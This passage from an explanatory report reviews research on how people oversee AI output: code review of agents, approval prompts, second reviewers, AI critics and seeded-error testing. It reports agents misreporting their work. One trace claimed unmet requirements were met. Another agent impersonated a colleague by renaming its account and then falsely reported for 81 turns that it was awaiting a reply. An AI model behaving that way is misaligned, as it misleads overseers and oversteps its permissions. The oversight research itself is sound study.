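
| Effect of the new display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
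| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. It is based on 11 answers with each display and treats them as if they came from different people, so the real uncertainty is larger. The time saved could be due to chance.

The last two rows of the results table suggest a more specific problem. With the original display, participants were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one. A team could have used that difference, for instance by having a colleague recheck every answer accepted with low confidence. The difference disappeared with the new display. This comparison rests on the same few answers, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

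Green check marks may be part of the cause. The researchers added them by hand to every requirement that the agent's trace described as met, even when the description was false. The marks therefore looked like independent verification but only repeated the agent's account. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

Participants could use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

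### A defect that passes the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* reports an experiment on trusting tests as a shortcut. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

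In one task, the code had to add up a gym member's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations, so it ignored refunds too. The amounts below are invented, but they show which tests could expose the mistake.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective code |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charges of $50 and $30 | $80 | $80 |
| Approved charge of $50, cancelled charge of $30 | $50 | $50 |
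| Approved charge of $50, refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Running the first test repeatedly would show nothing about refunds. The second tests a real requirement of the task, but the defective code still gives the right total. Correct code would also pass both tests, so passing them doesn't change the probability of this defect. Only the third test can change it. To think of that test, the reviewer has to ask how the code might mishandle a refund, or read the line that deals with refunds.

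Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. The researchers traced how far each of the 43 unsuccessful reviews got.

| Where the review stopped | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
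| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Most participants who missed a defect had done some extra checking, but in two thirds of the failures they never tested anything specific to the task. Asking the agent to "check the code" counted as a general check.

The checking participants had done may have reassured them. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were barely more confident when they had fixed the defect. Confidence was also a poor guide to which tasks were difficult. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, with an average confidence of 4.5. Only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back gym classes, yet confidence on that task averaged 4.1. Because success varied so much between tasks, the overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

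Time on task was more closely related to success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code after finding the problem, so the gap does not show that five more minutes of checking would have caught more defects. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the back-to-back classes and 6.1 on the refunds, so time was a poor guide to which defects they would find.

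The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses and heart activity with a watch. Neither measure reliably distinguished the participants who found a defect from those who missed it. Successful participants spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for the others, which may be because they stopped to read or think.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

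### What a visible failure changes

Between the rounds, the researchers told participants how their first three solutions had done. In the second round, participants were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised 54% of the silent defects, up from 31% in the first. One said that failing a task they thought had gone well made them suspect a trap. Practice may also explain some of the improvement. Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, going from 4.2 to 4.1.

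The suspicion was justified, since the agent's first attempt was defective in four of the six tasks. Developers seldom see so many defects at work, and they would probably catch a smaller share if defects were rarer. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more carefully if it mattered.

The effect of a visible failure may also fade quickly. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct solution came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). The second figure comes from only six people. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive.

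The drop to 9% is another reason for caution. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the failure made people more careful for a while and the effect then wore off, their success rate should have fallen back to about 39%. One correct solution might have left people less careful than before, but with six people, chance is at least as plausible.

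### Longer explanations

An agent's trace gives a reviewer something to inspect, though few people inspect all of it, while a chatbot's explanation often contains only reasons for its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether such reasons help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their 301 participants read questions along with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

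The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model's confidence was higher for the correct one 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Participants who read the model's ordinary explanations gave the correct answer a higher estimate only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model's probabilities therefore contained information about its reliability that its explanations did not convey.

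In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure the model sounded. For one model, GPT-3.5, a long explanation typically had 115 words, a short one had 34, and the shortest version was a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Across the three models, people's confidence rose with length, but their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones did not. They ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence, a difference that chance could explain. In signal detection terms, longer explanations made reviewers more willing to accept an answer but no more sensitive to errors.

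Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. Once a model has chosen an answer, it may also produce whatever text best fits that answer. In the multiple-choice experiments, the researchers took the model's most likely answer and then prompted it again for an explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the choice.

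Participants gave lower estimates of the model's accuracy when it sounded unsure. In the subset of ratings where the model's wording happened to match its real confidence, their estimates were closer to its true accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, because most participants did not know enough to replace an answer they doubted.

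These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which newer models have replaced. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, so the results may not apply to a specialist who can spot a false step in an argument.

Explanations can raise confidence less than other kinds of evidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people who checked claims with a model's explanation were less confident than those who used retrieved passages. They were less confident whether their judgements were right or wrong, so their lower confidence did not mean they were better at telling which judgements to doubt.

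### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

An explanation can reduce mistaken reliance if it makes the answer much easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) showed this in five studies with 731 people. In the main experiments, participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

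Highlighting the route made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small mazes, and the researchers found no clear effect in medium ones. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted wrong exits less often when they could see the route. A small maze takes little effort to solve without the route, but in a large one, checking whether the route crosses a wall is far less work than searching for the way out.

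Other people received the same route as written directions (left, up, right, up and so on). The directions contained all the information in the highlighted line, but people who received them accepted wrong exits about as often as those who had no explanation, apparently because matching a long list of directions to the maze was too much work.

These results fit the rule for when skipping a check is reasonable. The highlighted line reduced the effort of checking, while the written directions hardly did. Raising the benefit of checking also helped. In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

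In the most obvious version, the route changed colour after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, and each received three wrong suggestions. Even if all 45 decisions were independent, the true rate of accepting wrong exits could be as high as about 7%, by the rule of three.

Mazes suit explanations unusually well because the route is a complete proof of the answer. An exit is right if an unbroken path leads to it. Vasconcelos and colleagues also generated the routes themselves and made sure every wrong one contained a visible error. A language model, by contrast, can give a wrong answer with reasons that seem sound to a non-expert.

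Web searches are also hard to review because the mistake may be in something the agent never looked at. One of the Magentic-UI tasks was to find every appetiser with tuna on a recipe site. The agent usually went wrong because it did not scroll down to the examples in the appetiser section. A reviewer could confirm every recipe on the agent's list and still not know which ones were missing.

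## Which changes to the reviewing task help

A reviewer who searched the recipe site for tuna appetisers before reading the agent's list could compare it with their own results and would probably notice a missing dish. The search takes time, though, and helps only if the reviewer searches well. Other changes to the reviewing task also require time, money or patience, and each addresses only some causes of missed errors.

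### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Answering first is meant to stop the AI's answer from shaping the reviewer's own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it alongside two similar designs. They call these cognitive forcing functions because the designs interrupt people and push them to think before accepting an answer. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three meals out of four. Some people saw its suggestion and reasons at once. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

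| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

People followed fewer wrong suggestions with the forcing designs, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Over all meals, the forcing designs made no difference. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right. That fall may be noise, but it suggests that people partly followed the AI less whether it was right or wrong. On a stricter measure, which also required the right replacement, the drop in following wrong suggestions (from 30% to 26%) could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show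 that answering first works better than waiting.

This experiment provides fairly thin evidence that people dislike the designs that help them, though researchers often cite it for that finding. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system were not significant. The claim rests mainly on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. But people who are happy to follow an AI will tend to like it and to follow its mistakes, whatever the design.

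The people who most need forcing designs may also benefit least from them. On the stricter measure, only participants who enjoy demanding thinking improved significantly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who enjoy such thinking less.

A trial published in 2026 found no benefit from having physicians judge a case before seeing the AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who judged first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, and the trial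 was designed to detect only differences of ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

One reason may be that the AI's opinion was no longer independent. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system, which was supposed to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. A hospital could avoid this by withholding the physician's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

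The trial also provides little evidence about protection against wrong advice. The researchers planted no errors, and GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so physicians who followed it more would usually do better. Judging first can help more when the reviewer is about as good as the AI. It seemed to help somewhat in the experiment with imaginary aliens, but it didn't help the physicians who classified heart sounds.

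Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested a version that takes less work. In one of their experiments, 86 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, which happened in about 15% of cases. Their error rate was 6.8%, not significantly different from the 7.7% when the AI's answer was always visible. When the AI was wrong, they made the same mistake on their own 26% of the time, so no disagreement prompted them to look again.

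Having their own answer also gives reviewers a reason to resist the AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which 27 participants' first answers differed from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. Keeping a confident answer helps only if confident people are more often right, which was barely true of the programmers who reviewed code with silent defects.

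The main drawback of judging first is the time it takes, since the reviewer has to do much of the task. Even the 30-second wait would add more than three hours to a day of 400 items. Judging first may also have a benefit outside the review. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people reading about medical consultations were wary of AI that helped with diagnosis, but not if the physician had made an assessment before looking at the AI's.

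### Asking what the plan assumes

Reviewers can also answer a question about the AI's work instead of doing the work themselves. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before people could review the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and some had to do both.

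The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking both questions seemed no better and may have been worse. Yet users thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so their preferences would have been a poor guide to which question to keep.

A question about assumptions might have exposed the agent's guesses in the aquarium task. But Ghosh and colleagues tested writing tasks, and a plan made before the run can't include an assumption the agent makes halfway through. The question is also better suited to a plan someone reads once than to a command prompt that appears fifty times a day.

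### Warnings and training

Warning reviewers that the AI makes mistakes takes almost no effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. In an earlier experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people also followed an AI less when they were told it was less accurate, although its real accuracy stayed the same.

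That earlier result also shows the weakness of a general warning. It tells reviewers to doubt the AI more but not which answers to doubt or what an error looks like, so they may reject right answers along with wrong ones. In signal detection terms, it changes their criterion but does little for their sensitivity. A general warning is therefore most useful to people who trust the system too much.

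Training could help, but the evidence for it is limited. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did worse with flawed advice despite having taken a course in AI literacy. The study had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course helped. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested training on automation bias itself in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), a flight-simulation experiment. Trained participants followed fewer wrong recommendations than untrained ones, but missed just as many events that the automation had failed to announce. This makes sense, because trained people can question a recommendation they see, but nothing on the screen alerts them to an event the system missed.

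Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching did. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that public agencies should train people in how they make decisions, not only in how to use the tool. In his own research, people who worked with a system that gave direct answers came to rely on it more and later missed even obvious errors. Seeing their own mistakes may teach reviewers more than a course would. The programmers who reviewed code with silent defects fixed more of them after learning how they had done, though practice may explain part of the gain.

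### Showing how sure the system is

A system that displays its confidence could help reviewers decide where to spend their time, but the display can be only as good as the system's knowledge of its own errors. The internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured in language models separates right answers from wrong ones with a sensitivity of about 1. Suppose the reviewer with 400 items a day, whose own sensitivity is 2.3, combined this signal with their own judgement as well as possible. If the two sources of evidence were independent, the combined sensitivity would be

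√(2.3² + 1²) ≈ 2.5.

The reviewer's catch rate would rise from 75% to about 81% without more false alarms. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because people don't combine evidence perfectly, and a plausible mistake can fool both the model and the reviewer.

Experiments have found less than this. In the meal experiment, some people also saw a line stating the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. They did no better than people who saw only the suggestion and its reasons. Kokje and colleagues showed people a similarity score for each pair of faces and explained that the AI called any pair above 60% a match, so a score near 60% meant a close call. The scores did not improve performance. When people could choose whether to see the scores, they asked for only about 13% of them, apparently mostly when they already doubted the AI. They then became less likely to follow its advice,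 even when it was right.

Expressing the AI's uncertainty in words may work better than using numbers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a finding that people accept fewer wrong answers when the AI begins with something like "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depends on the phrasing. Showing the AI's confidence takes little effort to add. The main danger is that a wrong answer shown with high confidence gives the reviewer an extra reason to accept it.

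### A traffic light from other models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who had earlier found that flawed ChatGPT suggestions lowered physicians' scores, described a test of a remedy in a preprint posted in June 2026. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and inserted serious errors into half of the advice. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the rating.

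In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the group with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals made no difference where the advice was correct, they raised scores on the flawed cases by about 15 points. The trial is the best evidence in this section that a small change to the screen can reduce the harm from wrong advice.

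The researchers call the signals a behavioural nudge, meaning a change in how choices are presented that leaves people free to choose. But the traffic light also gave physicians new information, because it was based on three other models' ratings of the advice. Its value therefore depends on how well those models detect errors. They may detect errors that researchers insert more reliably than ChatGPT's own mistakes, some of which they would probably make too. Because both signals appeared together, the trial can't separate the traffic light's effect from the benchmark figure's.

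The signals would also be less likely to help in everyday use, where much less than half of the advice is wrong. Suppose 1% of it is wrong, and the light turns red for 90% of wrong advice and 5% of correct advice. Only about 15% of red lights would then mark wrong advice, and physicians might learn to ignore them. The remaining wrong advice would get a green light, which could make it harder to catch than with no light. Running three more models on every case adds some expense, but these effects on physicians' habits may be a bigger problem.

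### A second reviewer

A second person can catch what the first one overlooks, whatever the reason for the lapse. How much this helps depends on whether they tend to overlook the same errors. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of errors and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both miss an error with probability

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

For two reviewers who each miss 30%, this gives the following.

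| Correlation between misses | Errors both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% |
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 (always the same errors) | 30% |

If two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer prevents only about half as many misses as they would if the misses were independent. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer flags 5% of correct items independently and either can stop an item, together they stop nearly 10% of correct items.

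Two reviewers cost twice as much as one, unless each spends half as long on an item. On the invented curve from the section on time pressure, one reviewer catches 75% of errors in 54 seconds. Two reviewers with 27 seconds each would together catch 78% if their misses were independent, but only 66% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. In the second case, the company would do better to give one person the full 54 seconds.

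Reviewers can miss the same errors even when they don't influence each other, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. In the face-matching experiment, people's first answers were wrong in 11.7% of cases and the AI's in 7.5%, and neither had seen the other's answers. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in 0.9% of cases, but both were wrong in 1.9%. A correlation of only about 0.12 doubled the number of shared errors. Two people who read the same agent's trace, or see the same AI recommendation first, would probably share more errors, because the same false report can mislead both.

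Reviewers may also count on each other. A developer who knows that a colleague will read the change can reasonably spend less time on it, and the colleague may think the same. In the flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, two-person crews missed unannounced events and followed the automation's wrong directions as often as people working alone. In the experiment on rare targets mentioned earlier, searching in pairs did not improve performance. In both experiments, the pairs worked side by side on the same display.

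Double reading of mammograms works best when the second radiologist judges the images without seeing the first one's opinion. It also helps more with some scans than others. The Swedish MASAI trial reserved double reading for high-risk scans, apparently without missing more cancers. A company using AI agents could likewise reserve a second reviewer for actions that are hard to undo. Ideally, that reviewer should start from different evidence, such as the changed files, rather than the agent's summary.

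### Breaks, rotation and shorter sessions

The half-hour break in Mackworth's experiments had a measured benefit, but the task involved signals that appeared only briefly. The experiments on approval prompts and code review described so far did not test whether a break raises the catch rate.

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) gives the fullest set of recommendations for protecting reviewers. It argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and recommends enforced breaks and shared shifts so that nobody has to follow a long run alone. Reviewers would also rotate between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, and regularly practise their underlying work unaided. The paper also recommends that reviewers know the subject, do not benefit from approving the output, and have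 no productivity targets that punish careful checking.

The paper draws on research into automation and human attention, but it does not test the programme, and some of the proposals are new. It argues for rest and rotation because neither depends on tired people noticing that they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce confident, simplified plans that are harder to review properly.

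One objection they discuss is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often as part of a long plan. They also doubt that people will have enough time to adapt before the systems change again. Both points are plausible, but neither shows that a given schedule of breaks would work.

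Breaks can make the wait for a review much longer when reviewers are already busy. If work fills 80% of reviewers' time and the company adds a ten-minute break to every hour, the same work fills 96% of the time that remains. The queue formula from the section on time pressure then gives an average wait of 12 hours for a 30-minute code review, up from 2 hours, unless rested reviewers work faster. A company that adds breaks without hiring more reviewers may therefore leave more changes unreviewed.

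Practising without AI on real cases can also harm patients. At the detection rates in the Swedish trial, a screening programme that read a tenth of its scans without AI to keep radiologists in practice would find about 14 fewer cancers per 100,000 women. Practising on old scans with known outcomes would avoid that harm and show radiologists when they were wrong, but it would still take up their time.

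### Fewer prompts and machine checks

Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless items have good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. To reduce the number of items reviewers see, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers set fixed limits on what an agent may do without asking, automatically check anything that needs no human judgement, and use batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all the changes together. They would keep explicit approval for steps with serious consequences.

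Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are wrong. An automatic check lets 900 through, including one of the wrong ones, and sends the other 100 to a person. Errors now make up 9% of the items the reviewer sees, instead of 1%. The table uses the formula from the section on rare errors to calculate the best criterion, assuming that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| Items the person reviews | Sensitivity | Errors caught, of 10 | False alarms |
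|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 2 | 4.4 | 16 |
| The 100 selected | 2 | 7.6 | 14 |
| The 100 selected, which are harder to judge | 1 | 6.2 | 28 |

With the automatic check, the reviewer catches more errors and reads a tenth as many items. The increase in errors caught comes entirely from the change of criterion and doesn't include any benefit from having more time for each item.

The main objection to this arrangement is that if machines handle everything routine, the person sees only difficult or suspicious items, which are harder to tell apart. The last row allows for this by halving the reviewer's sensitivity. In the example, the check is still worth having, but false alarms nearly double. The reviewer may also gradually forget what ordinary output looks like, which Bainbridge thought essential for noticing that something is wrong. And if the automatic check gets worse, the person no longer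 sees the items that would reveal it.

Reviewing a random sample of the routine items, as some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already do, would solve part of this problem. Adding 10 of the 900 passed items to the 100 selected ones increases the reviewer's work by a tenth and lets them keep seeing some normal cases. The sample would include the one error that got through only about once in 90 times, but over weeks it could reveal that an automatic check had begun to let many errors through.

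A developer who reviews related changes in a batch can judge whether they make sense together, but may skim a large batch and miss one bad line. An agent could also do damage before the batch is complete, so batch review suits reversible edits but not actions such as making payments or deleting data. The classifier that blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, or a fixed limit on what the agent may do, can stop an action before it happens.

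### AI critics

An automatic check stops an item or lets it through, while an AI critic tells the reviewer what might be wrong with it. A critic could help most with errors people would not think to look for, such as the refund the defective code ignored. In an early test of the idea, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes by a language model, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time.

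The critic also invented problems. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone but reported fewer invented ones, so in that experiment they mainly helped by removing false alarms. The exact figures matter less than this division of work, because OpenAI was testing its own model and GPT-4 is now old.

In the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI compared the physician's diagnoses with its own, pointed out where they disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Physicians who judged the case first improved their scores by 6.8 points after seeing this. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. No group received the AI's diagnoses without the criticism, so the trial cannot show how much the criticism added. An earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary version of GPT-4 found almost no benefit, which suggests the new set-up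 helped, although the physicians in the later trial were also more used to working with AI.

Physicians who received the AI's criticism still did no better than the AI alone. The AI also tended to repeat the diagnoses the physician had entered, a fault that would matter in other kinds of review. In 10% of the cases where the physician went first, the AI left out the joint analysis.

The traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues came from a simple critic that rated the advice without explaining what was wrong with it. Because the trial used planted errors, it is better evidence that machine criticism can protect people from bad advice. It is uncertain whether written objections would protect them more. They would give a physician something specific to check, but a fluent objection to correct advice could also lead the physician to reject it. Researchers could test this by giving one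 group the coloured rating and another the same models' written objections, then counting how often each group rejects correct and wrong advice.

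## How to test the reviewer together with the model

To find out whether adding an AI critic or a second reviewer helps its staff catch more errors, a company has to test its reviewers and its model together and count the errors that still get through. That count depends on both the staff and the model, so a benchmark score for the model isn't enough, and neither is a test of the same staff with a different model.

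### Choosing the errors and the conditions

Before the test, someone has to decide which errors matter and how much harm each kind does. The model's real failures are a better starting point than errors that are easy to invent. In most of the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the original fault was a wrong decision or an invented fact about the state of the task. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

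A realistic test error for someone who reads agent traces would be something like a plausible wrong step early in the run, with evidence against it further down and status reports that sound normal. The reviewer can't count on the agents to point out the evidence. In 88% of the runs that contained such evidence, no agent acted on it.

The conditions should also match daily work. Reviewers need their usual tools, deadlines, number of items and session length. Errors should be as common as they normally are among the items that reach the reviewer, which can be very different from the model's overall error rate. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes an image classifier that passes about 1% of its images to a person. It was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it passed on. Its overall error rate was therefore under 3%, but the person saw a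 wrong classification for about 42% of the images they reviewed. A test with a 3% error rate would underestimate how well people do that job, while a test with a 42% error rate would overestimate how well a developer reviews commands when approving every one an agent wants to run.

### Human alone, AI alone, and both

The test needs three results on comparable items: the reviewer's without the AI, the AI's without a reviewer, and that of the two together. Comparing the joint result with the reviewer's shows how much the AI helps or harms the reviewer, and comparing it with the AI's shows whether the reviewer adds anything. The mammography experiment with wrong suggestions did not measure the reviewers without the AI, so it could not make the first comparison. The trial with fifty physicians also tested GPT-4 alone, which showed how much better it did than the physicians using it.

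*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compares how people check requests for default judgments, which courts issue when the person being sued does not respond, with and without AI help. Over 204 paired comparisons, AI help raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and cut review time by 24% to 34%. Reviewers with AI help correctly rejected more requests and correctly accepted more, so the gain did not come just from being stricter or more lenient. A court deciding whether to keep human reviewers would also need to know how accurate the AI was on the same cases without them.

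### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Overall accuracy does not reveal whether reviewers follow the AI too much or too little. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring the two mistakes separately. The reviewer answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. One measure covers the cases in which the reviewer was wrong and the AI was right:

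relative AI reliance = cases in which the reviewer adopts the AI's correct answer / all cases in which the reviewer was wrong and the AI right.

The other covers the cases in which the reviewer was right and the AI was wrong:

relative self-reliance = cases in which the reviewer keeps the correct answer / all cases in which the reviewer was right and the AI wrong.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reviewer would score 1 on each. Here is an invented example with 200 items.

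| Reviewer's first answer | AI's advice | Items | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 200 | 177 | 23 |

Relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 70%, and relative self-reliance is 6/10, or 60%. The reviewer alone is right on 160 items (80%), the AI alone on 180 (90%), and the two together on 177 (88.5%). The reviewer corrects six of the AI's errors but rejects nine of its correct answers, so the company would get three more items right without the review.

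In general, if *A* is the number of items on which only the AI is right and *H* the number on which only the reviewer is right, the pair beats the AI alone when

self-reliance × *H* > (1 − AI reliance) × *A*.

It beats the reviewer alone when

AI reliance × *A* > (1 − self-reliance) × *H*.

Both formulas assume that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. In the example, 21 is more than 4, so the AI helps the reviewer, but 6 is less than 9, so the reviewer does not help the AI.

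Relative self-reliance is easy to mistake for a catch rate, but it leaves out errors that the reviewer had also made independently, because the AI's advice did not change anything in those cases. Here, the AI made 20 errors, and the reviewer had independently made ten of the same mistakes. The reviewer caught only six of the 20, a catch rate of 30%. A company that reports only the two reliance measures will overlook the errors its reviewers share with the model, so it needs to report the catch rate as well.

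Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its answer, AI reliance rose to 39%. Self-reliance fell to 69%, but chance could easily explain that difference. The highlighting seems to have helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice.

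This experiment also shows that a test with an unrepresentative share of AI errors can make a useful AI look harmful. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Without highlighting, participants' accuracy fell by 1.6 points after they saw the advice. If the AI had been right 86% of the time, their accuracy would have risen by about 9 points, assuming that they responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment and that their errors were independent of the AI's.

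A single score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people got better at accepting correct advice or at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people better at adopting correct advice but worse at resisting wrong advice.

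Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's can make them more reluctant to follow it. Schemmer and colleagues think this may explain why participants in their experiment relied little on the AI. If reviewers normally see the AI's answer at once, the test should include a group that works that way. An evaluator could then use the answers of another group, which never saw the advice, to estimate what those reviewers would have decided alone. The estimate is a group average, so the evaluator can't tell which individuals changed their minds.

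### Fake weapons in real luggage

Controlled experiments like these take reviewers away from their work. A company can instead measure its reviewers on the job by placing known errors, called seeded errors, among the real items. Airports have long used this method. At many of them, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and the security officer screening the bag should report it.

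*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes three purposes of this practice. Fake threats make targets less rare, which should make screeners more willing to report them. They also give screeners feedback on their performance, which real threats appear too rarely to provide. Finally, they let the airport calculate each screener's catch rate. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

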